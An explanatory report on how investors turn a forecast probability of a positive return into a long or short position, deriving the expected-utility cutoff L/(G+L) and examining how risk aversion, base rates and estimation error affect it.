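# Turning the probability of a positive return into a long or short position: expected-utility decision rules

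## The forecast, the two positions and the four outcomes

An investor can buy an asset if they expect its price to rise, or bet against it if they expect a fall. Forecasters rarely know which will happen, but they can give a probability, such as a 55% chance that the price will be higher a month from now. The investor then has to turn that probability into an action. Under expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the investor works out how good each action would be on average, given the probability, and takes the better one. With only two actions, this means buying when the probability of a rise is above a cutoff and betting against the asset when it is below.

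Many decisions outside finance have the same form. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, group going long in a security with making a loan, hiring a candidate and letting a foreign plant species into a country. In each case someone must choose between two actions before learning which of two outcomes holds, and the two possible mistakes are seldom equally harmful.

### Returns, long positions and short positions

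The return on an asset over a period is the change in its price as a percentage of the starting price. An asset that goes from $100 to $103 in a month has a return of 3%. Research on stocks often uses the excess return instead, which is the return minus the risk-free interest rate. *International Sign Predictability of Stock Returns* (Nyberg and Pönkä, 2015) uses monthly excess returns, so a month in which shares gained 0.2% and the risk-free rate was 0.3% counts as negative.

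A long position means holding the asset and gains when the return is positive, while a short position gains when the return is negative. An investor can take a short position by borrowing the asset, selling it and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price, or by selling a futures contract. Futures are the easier example because buying and selling them work in nearly the same way.

A futures contract commits the seller to deliver, and the buyer to accept, a fixed quantity of something on a set date at a price they agree on now. Mississippi State University Extension's *Introduction to Futures Markets* explains that traders can sell corn they do not own because they are selling only a promise to deliver it, which they can cancel by buying back the same contract before the delivery date. One corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so at $4.00 a bushel it is worth $20,000. If the price rises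 to $4.10 the next day, the contract is worth $20,500. The buyer has gained $500, and the seller has lost $500 because buying back the contract would now cost that much more. If the price had fallen to $3.90 instead, the seller would have gained $500 and the buyer would have lost $500.

Many people who sell futures are hedging rather than betting on a fall. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*, a guide from the US futures regulator, describes a Kansas wheat farmer who sells ten contracts at $3.50 a bushel before the harvest and buys them back at $3.00. The farmer gains 50 cents on each of 50,000 bushels, or $25,000, which makes up for the lower price of the crop. The investor in this report has no crop, and takes the short position only because a fall looks likely enough to make the position worthwhile.

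Futures traders put down a deposit, called margin, instead of the full price. The CFTC gives a typical range of 2 to 10 percent of the contract's value, and Mississippi State University Extension gives 5 to 15 percent. With a 10% deposit, the 2.5% rise in corn would earn the buyer 25% of the deposit and lose the seller the same amount. To exclude this effect, every return below is a percentage of the full value of the position. For now, we also ignore trading costs, borrowing fees and the option of staying out of the market. Without those costs and fees, a short position earns exactly the negative of what a long position earns.

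### The direction forecast

A direction forecast, written p, is an estimate of the probability that the next period's return will be positive, so the estimated probability of a zero or negative return is 1 − p. Nyberg and Pönkä condition the forecast on information available before the period begins, such as past returns and interest rates. Returns of exactly zero are rare. Nyberg and Pönkä group them with negative returns, while Levy and Lopes (2021), in *Trend-Following strategies via Dynamic Momentum Learning*, group them with positive ones. The forecast does not measure the size of the return, so p could be 0.55 both for an asset that typically moves 1% in a month and for one that typically moves 10%.

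The forecast ignores the size of the return mainly because attempts to forecast the return itself have gone badly. The usual method fits a straight-line relation between next month's return and variables such as interest rates. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, cite many studies in which such regressions perform poorly out of sample, meaning on data later than the data used to fit them. The regressions often fail to beat a forecast that always equals the historical average.

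Any return is the product of its sign and its magnitude, and the two may depend on different variables. In the monthly US stock data that Brou and Luger use, the short-term interest rate has a weak correlation with the sign of the next return (−0.143) and a weaker one with the return itself (−0.097). Brou and Luger also construct an artificial example in which one signal determines the sign of the return and a second determines its magnitude, so the two signals together predict it perfectly. Yet the best linear forecast gives the second signal no weight and leaves about 60% of the variance unexplained.

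There is also a theoretical reason to expect the sign of returns to be somewhat predictable. *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts* (He, Lyu and Zhou, 2024) makes the argument for the chance that a stock beats the market, building on Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), and the same reasoning applies to the chance of a positive return. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability p of a positive return is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 0.5% a month, p is about 0.60 when σ is 2% and about 0.54 when σ is 5%. Volatility is much easier to forecast than the mean, because calm months tend to follow calm months, so p can change predictably even if the mean does not. But a predictable change in p is not by itself a reason to switch between long and short. The average return is 0.5% in both cases, so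 an investor who cares only about the average should be long in both.

The other reason for forecasting direction is that many strategies need only the direction. In Robert Merton's 1981 model of market timing, as Nyberg and Pönkä recall, fund managers allocate money according to the sign of the return, not its value. Trend-following funds are similar. Their simplest rule is to buy whatever has risen over the past twelve months and sell whatever has fallen, and they set the size of each position separately, from the asset's recent volatility. For such a fund, a forecast that is close to the actual return but has the wrong sign leads to a loss. Suppose the return turns out to be +1%. A forecast of −0.5% misses by 1.5 points and a forecast of +4% misses by 3, but only the second leads the fund to buy. Cook, in a teaching note on forecast evaluation, credits Leitch and Tanner (1991) with the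 point that a forecast can be less accurate by the standard measures and still preferable when the sign is what matters.

### One period, and then the next

Levy and Lopes apply direction forecasts to 56 futures contracts on stock indices, commodities, government bonds and currencies, with monthly data from 1980 to 2020. Their procedure shows the order of events that all these rules share. For a single contract it runs like this:

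1. At the end of March the investor collects the data, including March's return.
2. A statistical model converts the data into p, the probability of a positive return in April.
3. The investor compares p with the cutoff and goes long or short.
4. April passes, and at the end of the month the investor sees the return.
5. The investor updates the estimates. The new observation changes the forecasting model, and it also enters the record of past gains and losses, from which the investor judges how much a rise or a fall is worth.

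The end of April is then the starting point for May. Statisticians call a procedure like this sequential because the investor makes the same decision every period, each time with one more observation. Levy and Lopes give each contract its own cycle and use its first 36 months to train the model before counting any trades towards the results.

The order matters because it is easy to use later data by accident. A cutoff or average loss computed from all 40 years reflects crashes that an investor in 1990 could not have known about. The April decision can use only data from March or earlier.

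### Utility and risk aversion

Choosing the action that is better on average requires a measure of how good each outcome is. Utility is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Choosing the option with the highest average payoff in money is often a bad rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it pays 10,000 on average. Bernoulli held that a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a poor man would not, because each extra ducat matters less the more ducats one has.

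Setting utility equal to the square root of wealth reproduces this. Someone who owns exactly 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9. If he buys the ticket, he is equally likely to end up with 20,000 ducats, a utility of about 141.4, or with nothing, a utility of zero. The average is 70.7, so he should keep his money. Someone with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 without the ticket. If he buys it, he is equally likely to end up with 991,000 or 1,011,000 ducats, and his average utility is about 1,000.5. He should buy, though the gain is small.

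The poor man is risk-averse because he prefers a sure sum to a gamble that pays more on average. An investor whose utility rises in a straight line with money is risk-neutral and considers only the average payoff.

The best decision depends on the forecast and on the sizes of the utilities, not just their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a dry walk with it 5, and getting wet 0. Then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order and the chance of rain are unchanged, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

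### The four outcomes

An investor can go long or short, and the return can be positive or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The payoff table lists their utilities. G is the average gain when the return is positive, and L is the average loss, written as a positive number, when it is not. For example, an asset might have a G of 3% and an L of 4%. For a risk-neutral investor, utility is the return on the position.

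| | The return is positive | The return is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | The investor holds an asset that rises: +3% | The investor holds an asset that falls: −4% |
| **Short** | The investor has bet against an asset that rises: −3% | The investor has bet against an asset that falls: +4% |

Treating every rise as 3% and every fall as 4% is a simplification, since actual returns scatter widely around their averages.

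Elliott and Lieli's main condition on such a table is that being long must have higher utility than being short in a rise, and lower utility in a fall. Otherwise one action could be at least as good in both cases, and the forecast would be irrelevant. They also assume that the action does not affect the probability of a rise, which is reasonable for a small investor but less so for a fund so large that its own selling pushes the price down.

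Risk aversion would change the entries only slightly at this scale. With square-root utility and a starting wealth of 100, a 3% gain adds 0.149 to utility and a 3% loss subtracts 0.151. Over one month, the difference between 3% and 4% matters far more than the curvature of this utility function.

A risk-neutral investor should go long when p is above one half if rises and falls are the same size on average. Levy and Lopes call one half the most direct and simple choice of threshold and use it for their main results. In the table, however, rises average 3% and falls average 4%, so the threshold is higher. At p = 0.50 the long position earns 0.50 × 3% − 0.50 × 4% = −0.5% on average, and the short position earns +0.5%. At p = 0.55 the asset is more likely to rise than to fall, but the long position still loses 0.15% on average because the falls are larger. At p = 0.60 the long position gains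 0.2% on average. If rises averaged 4% and falls 3%, the threshold would be below one half, and the long position would have a positive average return even at p = 0.45.

Direction forecasts for monthly returns tend to be close to one half (the best of Levy and Lopes's models picked the right side 53.3% of the time). An investor who uses a threshold of 0.50 when the payoffs call for one a few points higher could therefore be on the wrong side in a large share of months. With G at 3% and L at 4%, the switch from short to long comes where the two expected utilities are equal, at a probability between 0.55 and 0.60.

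## Comparing the two expected utilities and finding the cutoff

The exact switching point comes from a few lines of algebra. They work for any payoff table, whether its entries are returns, dollars or something harder to measure. Write U(long, rise) for the utility of being long when the return is positive, and U(long, fall) for the utility of being long when it is zero or negative. U(short, rise) and U(short, fall) are the matching entries for a short position. The two expected utilities are then:

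Expected utility of long = p × U(long, rise) + (1 − p) × U(long, fall)

Expected utility of short = p × U(short, rise) + (1 − p) × U(short, fall)

Besides their main strategy with its threshold of one half, Levy and Lopes ran a version that computes these two numbers and takes the position with the higher one. To see what that comparison depends on, subtract the second line from the first and group the terms that share a probability:

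Long minus short = p × [U(long, rise) − U(short, rise)] − (1 − p) × [U(short, fall) − U(long, fall)]

Each bracket compares the two positions in the same state of the world. The bracket next to p is the utility an investor gives up by being short in a rise, which is the cost of a wrong short, a. The bracket next to 1 − p is the utility given up by being long in a fall, the cost of a wrong long, b. So the difference is pa − (1 − p)b, and going long is better when

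pa > (1 − p)b

Adding pb to both sides gives p(a + b) > b, and dividing by a + b gives the rule:

Go long when p > c, where c = b / (a + b)

Elliott and Lieli's condition on the payoff table guarantees that a and b are positive. When p equals c, the two actions are equally good. Levy and Lopes go long in that case, but ties are rare enough that the choice hardly matters.

The rule may be easier to remember as odds. Going long is better when p/(1 − p), the odds of a rise, are greater than b/a. If a wrong long is twice as bad as a wrong short, a rise must be more than twice as likely as a fall to justify going long, so the cutoff is two thirds. The cutoff is one half only when a = b, so an investor who goes long whenever a rise is more likely than a fall implicitly assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad.

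### Why only the differences matter

The cutoff b/(a + b) depends on the four utilities only through the differences a and b. Adding 10 to every utility changes neither difference. Multiplying every utility by 100 multiplies both differences by 100, and the factor cancels. The cutoff should be unaffected by these changes because utility has no natural zero or unit.

Adding one constant to both entries for a rise and a different constant to both entries for a fall also leaves the choice of position unchanged. For example, suppose a risk-neutral investor's employer pays a bonus in every month when the market goes up. The investor receives the bonus whether long or short, so it doesn't affect which position to take.

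Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses this freedom to make utilities easier to obtain. The decision maker gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then places the others by comparing them with gambles between those two. In the running example, where G is 3% and L is 4%, the best outcome is +4% and the worst is −4%. The utility of −3% is the chance of +4%, with −4% otherwise, that the investor would find as good as losing 3% for certain. For a risk-neutral investor this is 0.125, since that gamble also loses 3% on average. The utility of +3%, found the same way, is 0.875. On this scale a = 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75 and b = 1 − 0 = 1, so the cutoff is 1/1.75, or 0.571.

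### The running example

Working in percentages gives the same answer more directly. For an investor who cares only about the average return, being short in a rise means losing 3% instead of gaining 3%, so a is 6 percentage points. Being long in a fall means losing 4% instead of gaining 4%, so b is 8 points. The cutoff is 8/(6 + 8) = 4/7, or about 0.571. For a rise of G and a fall of L, a is 2G and b is 2L, so the formula reduces to c = L/(G + L).

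| p | Average return, long | Average return, short | Long minus short | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.85% | +0.85% | −1.7 points | Short |
| 0.50 | −0.50% | +0.50% | −1.0 points | Short |
| 0.55 | −0.15% | +0.15% | −0.3 points | Short |
| 0.571 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.60 | +0.20% | −0.20% | +0.4 points | Long |
| 0.70 | +0.90% | −0.90% | +1.8 points | Long |

People tend to find the row for p = 0.55 odd because the rule shorts an asset that will probably rise. Over 100 such months, the investor would expect to lose 3% in 55 of them and gain 4% in the other 45. Without compounding, the losses total 165 percentage points and the gains total 180, so the short position comes out 15 points ahead, or 0.15% a month, even though it loses in most months.

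Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, applied similar reasoning to monetary policy in a 2004 passage that McDonald, Thamotheram and colleagues (2016) quote. He wrote that when some outcomes would do more harm than others, a central bank has to consider the distribution of possible outcomes as well as the most likely path for the economy.

For this investor, the cutoff is the break-even probability, at which holding the asset earns nothing on average. The rule is then to go long when the average return implied by p, G and L is positive. Writing it as a cutoff is still useful because it separates the forecaster's probability, p, from the investor's cutoff, c. The cutoff form also works for investors who care about more than the average return.

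Risk aversion barely moves the cutoff. For the square-root investor with a starting wealth of 100, a is 0.3000 and b is 0.4001, which raises the cutoff from 0.5714 to 0.5715. Chronopoulos, Papadimitriou and Vlastakis, in *Information demand and stock return predictability*, use a different function, −e^(−Aw), where w is wealth and A measures risk aversion. With their value of A = 3 and a starting wealth of 1, the cutoff in the running example is 0.5717. Even if rises averaged 30% and falls 40%, the square-root investor's cutoff would be only about 0.574. The effect is small because long and short positions in the same asset are about equally risky, so an investor who dislikes risk gains little by switching between them.

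### How much a wrong position costs

The difference between the two expected utilities was pa − (1 − p)b, which is the same as p(a + b) − b. Taking out the factor a + b gives

Advantage of long over short = (a + b)(p − c)

For the risk-neutral investor, this difference is 2(G + L)(p − c), or 14 × (p − 0.571) percentage points in the running example. The factor of 2 arises because the alternative to the long position is a short position, not cash. The long position earns (G + L)(p − c) on average, and the short position earns the negative of that.

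Each percentage point between p and the cutoff is therefore worth 0.14% of the position per month. Suppose the true probability of a rise is 0.56 and the forecaster says 0.58. The investor goes long when short would have been better, which costs 0.16% on average. If the true probability is 0.45 and the forecaster still says 0.58, the same position costs 1.7%. But if the true probability is 0.90 and the forecaster says 0.60, the 30-point error costs nothing, because the investor goes long either way.

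An investor who uses a cutoff of 0.50 instead of 0.571 takes a different position only when p is between the two. The cost is 1% a month when p is 0.50 and falls to zero at 0.571. If the forecasts were spread evenly across that range, the cost would average 0.5% in the affected months, which is a lot for a monthly return. Using 0.55 instead of 0.571 costs at most 0.3% in any month, and only when p is between those two values.

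The cutoff depends only on the ratio of a to b, but the gap between the two expected utilities at a given distance from the cutoff depends on a + b. An asset with average gains of 9% and average losses of 12% has the same cutoff as the running example, 4/7, but each percentage point of distance from it widens the gap by 0.42%, three times as much as in that example.

### The weather forecaster's version

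Meteorologists worked out this rule decades before economists applied it to markets. Richardson traces it to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits Thompson (1950) with the cost-loss model, which became the standard form of the rule.

In the cost-loss model, someone has to decide whether to pay for protection against bad weather. Suppose a fruit grower can spend $100 tonight to protect a crop from a frost that would otherwise destroy $1,000 worth of fruit. Doing nothing before a frost leaves the grower $900 worse off than protecting the crop would have, and protecting it when no frost comes wastes $100. The general formula gives a cutoff of 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1, so the grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. When protection is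 fully effective, the cutoff is always the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

Richardson lists estimates of this ratio from real decisions, including 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority that waited until ice was more likely than not would grit too rarely. The same error is easier to overlook in investing because the cutoff is much closer to one half.

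Risk aversion affects the grower's decision more than the investor's. Protection replaces a gamble with a fixed cost, so a grower who worries about a large loss will pay for it at a probability below 10%.

Wilks uses the model to show what happens when a forecaster gives only a yes or no instead of a probability. In a hypothetical but realistic set of forecasts, bad weather occurs 30% of the time and the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Wilks's figures imply that a user with the grower's costs who sees the probabilities and applies the 10% cutoff spends an average of $71 per occasion. If the forecaster instead issues a warning only when the probability is at least one half, a user who follows the warnings spends an average of $118. Protecting every time would cost $100.

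A forecaster who gives only a yes or no in effect makes the decision for everyone, using a cutoff that suits only some of them. According to Wilks, Gringorten made a similar argument in 1950, deriving an equivalent model to show why forecasters and decision makers should keep their roles separate. The argument also applies to a market analyst who announces "up" whenever p is above 0.5. Two investors with different costs can reasonably take opposite positions on the same forecast, but only if the analyst tells them the probability. They also need the probability to be calibrated, or to know how to correct it, because the rule treats p as the true probability.

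*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to a health authority that must decide each autumn whether to prepare for a severe flu season. One of the models it examines gave a severe season a probability of 0.1 or less in five of the seven years with a forecast. The model gave 0.385 in 2015, which was not severe, and 0.545 in 2017, which was. An authority with a cutoff of 0.5 would have prepared only in 2017 and made no mistakes. With a cutoff of 0.3 it would also have prepared needlessly in 2015, and with a cutoff of 0.6 it would never have prepared. Seven years is far too few to rate the model, but the example shows how much a forecast's value depends on the user's cutoff.

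Gerlee and colleagues also derive a counterpart of the advantage formula. They compare two forecasts that err by the same amount in opposite directions and lead to different actions. Their expected expenses differ by the loss multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the cutoff.

### Granger and Pesaran's version

Economists mostly evaluated forecasts by their statistical accuracy, such as the average squared error. The econometrician Clive Granger doubted this practice early on. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, describes an example from a 1969 paper in which a bank has to decide how large a computer to buy for its accounts. If the bank overestimates its future business, it pays for a larger computer than it needs, and if it underestimates, the computer cannot handle all the accounts. There is no reason to expect these two errors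 to cost the same, or to expect the cost to grow with the square of the error.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed judging forecasts by their average realized value to the decision maker. In a follow-up, *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy* (2000), they pointed out that meteorologists had kept using decision theory to evaluate forecasts, while standard texts on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

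Their basic model has two states and two actions. In Clements's account the states are "bad" and "good", and the decision maker can act or not. His illustration is gritting the roads before a possible frost. The cutoff he derives is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of failing to act when action was needed. If the action is going long and the event is a rise, these are b and a, and the cutoff is b/(a + b) again. (The label "bad" fits a frost better than a rising market, but the algebra does not depend on it.)

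To score the forecasts, the evaluator takes each period in which the forecast was above the cutoff, adding a if the event happened and subtracting b if it did not. Periods below the cutoff score zero because the result of not acting is the baseline. In the running example, a long position scores +6 in a rise and −8 in a fall.

Suppose that an asset rises in six of ten months and falls in the other four. One forecaster's probabilities are always above the cutoff, so an investor who follows them is always long, is right in six months and scores 36 − 32 = 4. Another forecaster's probabilities are above the cutoff only once, in a month when the asset rises. An investor who follows them is short in the other nine months and is right in only five months, but scores 6. The second investor also has the higher total return, 4% compared with 2%.

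Counting correct calls would rank these two forecasters in the wrong order. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) extends the argument to measures of success that use the size of each move as well as its sign. Average squared error has a similar weakness. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, showed that using it implies highly restrictive and rather unrealistic assumptions about what the decision maker wants. Even so, McDonald and colleagues observed in 2016 that many of the techniques central banks used still assessed forecasts by statistical rather than economic measures. Statistical and economic measures do sometimes agree. Granger and Pesaran identified conditions under which the economic value of a set of forecasts is proportional to the Kuipers score, a measure of accuracy from meteorology.

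Chronopoulos and colleagues apply Granger and Pesaran's rule to daily forecasts of whether the S&P 500 will rise. Their cutoff has the same form as the grower's, but its inputs are harder to estimate. The grower knows roughly what protection costs and what the crop is worth, whereas an investor has to decide before learning how large the next rise or fall will be. Chronopoulos and colleagues follow Granger and Pesaran in estimating the size of a rise as the average of past positive returns and the size of a fall as the average of past negative returns, using only returns up to the day of the decision.

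## Estimating the payoffs from past gains and losses

Levy and Lopes also estimate G and L from averages of past returns. In an appendix, they subtract a risk penalty from each entry of the payoff table to account for the investor's risk aversion. The penalty does not change the decision, because it is the same for long and short positions.

### The recipe

At the end of each month, the investor does the following for each asset:

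1. Separate the asset's past monthly returns into positive and negative ones.
2. Calculate the average of each group, which gives G and L, and the standard deviation of each group, which measures how widely its returns scatter around that average.
3. Multiply each standard deviation by γ/(2(1 + γ)), where γ measures risk aversion. This is the penalty, and it applies to both positions.
4. Fill in the payoff table and take the position with the higher expected utility.

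Levy and Lopes use a γ of 10 elsewhere in the paper, which makes the multiplier 10/22, or about 0.45. In the running example, suppose that past gains have a standard deviation of 2.2% and past losses one of 3.3%. The penalties are then 1.0 for a rise and 1.5 for a fall, and the payoff table becomes:

| | The return is positive | The return is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 3 − 1.0 = 2.0 | −4 − 1.5 = −5.5 |
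| **Short** | −3 − 1.0 = −4.0 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |

If p is 0.55, the long position has an expected utility of 0.55 × 2.0 − 0.45 × 5.5 = −1.375. The short position has a higher one, −0.55 × 4.0 + 0.45 × 2.5 = −1.075, so the investor goes short. Without the penalties, the expected utilities were −0.15 for the long position and +0.15 for the short. The penalties lowered both by 1.225, so the gap between them stayed at 0.3.

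This procedure determines only the direction of the trade. Levy and Lopes set the size of each position from the asset's recent volatility, so a long or a short position in the same contract in the same month would be the same size.

Each new month changes only one of the two averages. If the record has 21 rises averaging 3% and 15 falls averaging 4%, the cutoff is 0.571. If the asset then falls by 6%, L increases to 4.125% and the cutoff to 0.579. If it falls by only 1%, L decreases to 3.81% and the cutoff to 0.560. A fall can therefore make the investor more willing to go long, because the cutoff depends on how large falls are and not on how often they happen, which matters for p.

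### Why risk aversion cancels

The two entries for a rise contain the same penalty, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so a wrong short still costs 2G. Likewise, a wrong long still costs 2L. The cutoff is therefore L/(G + L) for any γ, and investors with a γ of 1, 10 or 100 would all take the same positions.

The penalties are equal because a short position's returns are the long position's returns with the signs reversed, which does not change their spread. A penalty based on the variance would cancel for the same reason. The result depends on the investor having to choose between long and short positions of equal size, so it no longer holds if the investor can also keep the money in cash.

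The recipe is a simplified version of a utility function that Levy and Lopes use to compare whole strategies. There they follow Fleming, Kirby and Ostdiek (2001), in *The Economic Value of Volatility Timing*, who measured how much a short-horizon investor gains by adjusting to changes in volatility. The function is quadratic:

U(R) = R − [γ/(2(1 + γ))] × R²

R is the value at the end of the month of each dollar invested, so R is 1 + r for a long position and 1 − r for a short one, where r is the asset's return. The risk penalty might not cancel in the full function, so it is worth checking. The difference between the two values of R is 2r, and the difference between their squares is 4r. Hence

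U(long) − U(short) = 2r − [γ/(2(1 + γ))] × 4r = 2r/(1 + γ)

With a γ of 10, a wrong short costs 6/11 of a percentage point and a wrong long costs 8/11, compared with 6 and 8 in the recipe. Risk aversion shrinks both costs by the same factor, so the cutoff is still 4/7.

Under quadratic utility, the payoff table can treat every rise as 3% and every fall as 4%, because the difference in utility between a long and a short position is proportional to the return r. Only the average rise and the average fall therefore matter, however widely returns scatter around them.

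Quadratic utility is a strange description of an investor, though. It peaks when R is (1 + γ)/γ, which is 1.1 for a γ of 10, so this investor would prefer a gain of 10% to one of 12%. The rule still works, because being short during a 12% rise is worse than being long.

### Exponential utility

Risk aversion does not cancel under exponential utility, −e^(−Aw), the function that Chronopoulos and colleagues use. For an investor with a starting wealth of 1, the cost of a wrong short is

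a = e^(−A) × (e^(AG) − e^(−AG)) = 2e^(−A) × sinh(AG)

where sinh(x), the hyperbolic sine, stands for (e^x − e^(−x))/2. The cost of a wrong long has the same form with L in place of G, so

c = sinh(AL) / (sinh(AG) + sinh(AL))

For small values of x, sinh(x) is almost equal to x, and the formula reduces to L/(G + L). For larger values, sinh(x) grows faster than x, which gives more weight to the larger of the two moves. In the running example, falls are larger than rises, so the cutoff increases with A.

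If an investor's p is exactly 4/7, the long and short positions both earn zero on average and have the same variance. The long position gains 3% with probability 4/7 and loses 4% with probability 3/7, and the short position has the opposite payoffs. An investor with quadratic utility is indifferent between them, but one with exponential utility prefers the short position because its largest loss is 3% rather than 4%.

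The next table gives the cutoff for several values of A. The middle column uses the formula with every rise at 3% and every fall at 4%. The last column keeps the same averages, but the sizes of rises and falls each follow a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero. Most moves are therefore small, and a few are several times the average.

| A | Cutoff if every move is average | Cutoff if the sizes scatter |
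|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.580 |
| 30 | 0.595 | 0.658 |

Brou and Luger test their strategies with risk aversion of 3, 5 and 10, though with other utility functions. Between 3 and 10, the cutoff moves by less than one percentage point. Someone with an A of 30 would give up 7.7% of their wealth to avoid an even bet on gaining or losing 10% of it, which is extreme risk aversion.

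Borrowing can have the same effect on a more ordinary investor. Someone with an A of 3 who holds a futures position worth ten times their wealth multiplies every gain and loss by ten, and so has the same cutoff as an unleveraged investor with an A of 30. The scatter of returns then matters a great deal, and L/(G + L) is too low by about nine percentage points. Without the leverage, L/(G + L) is close enough for this investor.

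### The cutoff and the base rate

The cutoff has a simple relation to the base rate, the share of past months in which the return was positive. Levy and Lopes do not discuss it, but it takes two lines to derive. Write m for the average of all past returns, rises and falls together. Then

m = base rate × G − (1 − base rate) × L = base rate × (G + L) − L

Dividing by G + L and rearranging gives

c = base rate − m/(G + L)

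This identity holds exactly in any record if the investor calculates all four quantities from the same months. If an asset's average return was positive, its cutoff is below its base rate. If the asset in the running example rose in 60% of past months, its average return was 0.2%, and the cutoff is 0.60 − 0.2/7 = 0.571. If it rose in only 55% of past months, its average return was −0.15%, and the cutoff is 0.55 + 0.15/7, again 0.571.

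An investor who has no forecasting model and uses the base rate as p will therefore go long whenever the past average return is positive. For a stock index, this usually means always being long. For each of 487 months from 1981 to 2021, Brou and Luger calculated the average excess return of the S&P 500 over the previous 400 months. Every average was positive, so an investor following this rule would have been long in every month. A short position is justified only when the forecast is below the base rate by more than m/(G + L).

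The size of that gap depends on the asset. Levy and Lopes list the average return and volatility of each futures contract in their data. The base rates and cutoffs below are new calculations from those figures, assuming monthly returns are normally distributed.

| Contract | Average return a year | Volatility a year | Base rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 10-year Treasury | 4.4% | 6.6% | 0.576 | 0.456 |
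| S&P 500 | 8.7% | 15.4% | 0.565 | 0.463 |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| FTSE MIB (Italy) | −2.3% | 25.3% | 0.490 | 0.506 |

The rule goes short on the S&P 500 only when the forecast is at least ten percentage points below the base rate, and on the Treasury contract only when it is at least twelve points below. Real stock returns are not quite normal. Large falls are more common than large rises, which raises L and the cutoff. But for a given average return the base rate also rises, so the gap between the two stays at about m/(G + L).

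An asset can also rise most of the time but lose money on average, in which case the cutoff is above the base rate. According to *Digging into September*, a commentary from the US broker E*TRADE, the S&P 500 rose more than 70% of the time on the sixth trading day of September between 1991 and 2025, yet its average return on that day was negative. The cutoff must therefore be above 0.70, and the falls must have averaged more than 2.3 times the size of the rises. An investor who looked only at the base rate would have been long every year and lost money. But there were at most ten falls, so one or two bad days could account for the negative average.

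When the average return is zero, the cutoff and the base rate are equal, whatever their value. The simple model in *Trend followers lose more often than they gain* is an example, with individual trades in place of months. The average profit per trade is always zero, but the share of winning trades falls from one half towards zero as volatility rises. In this model, the share reflects the style of trading and doesn't show whether the trading is any good.

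### How much the estimate varies by chance

G and L are averages of a limited number of past returns, so the cutoff is itself an estimate. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), a study of software agents that traded in simulation on live market data, advises investors to calculate the break-even hit rate, 1/(1 + payoff ratio), compare it with the actual hit rate, and ask how uncertain the actual hit rate is. The payoff ratio is the average win divided by the average loss, so the break-even hit rate equals L/(G + L). One agent's hit rate was 2.1 points below break-even, with an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points, so it could easily have been breaking even.

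Those agents traded with preset stop-losses and profit targets and kept to their stop-losses almost perfectly, so their rules largely determined the break-even rate. An investor who holds a contract for a month without such rules has to estimate the break-even rate, which adds another source of error.

Levy and Lopes do not report how large this error is, but it is possible to approximate it. Assume again that the sizes of gains and losses are roughly half-normal. The standard deviation of a half-normal distribution is 0.756 times its mean, so an average of n gains has a standard error of 0.756/√n as a fraction of G. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of L to G, and combining the errors in the two averages gives

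Standard error of c ≈ c(1 − c) × 0.756 × √(1/number of rises + 1/number of falls)

With 18 rises and 18 falls and a cutoff of 0.571, the standard error is 0.245 × 0.756 × 0.333, or about six percentage points. Levy and Lopes begin trading each contract after 36 months, so an investor following them would start with a standard error of about this size. After 360 months, it falls to about two points.

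How much six points matters depends on how far the forecasts move, and they tend to stay close to one half. Levy and Lopes searched for the best cutoff by trial and considered none outside 0.45 to 0.55, because values much further out tended to produce misleading signals. Suppose an asset's true cutoff is 0.50 and its forecasts always fall between 0.45 and 0.55. If the estimated cutoff is outside that range, the investor takes the same position every month, whatever the forecast. The table shows how likely this is.

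| Months of data | Standard error of the cutoff | Chance that the forecasts have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6.3 points | 43% |
| 120 | 3.4 points | 15% |
| 360 | 2.0 points | 1% |

With three years of data, there is a 43% chance that the forecasting model has no influence at all on the trades.

The running example has the same problem. If p is 0.60 and the true cutoff is 0.571, the investor should go long. With 36 months of data, there is about a one in three chance that the estimated cutoff is above 0.60 and the investor goes short, which costs 0.4% on average in that month. With 360 months, the chance is about 7%.

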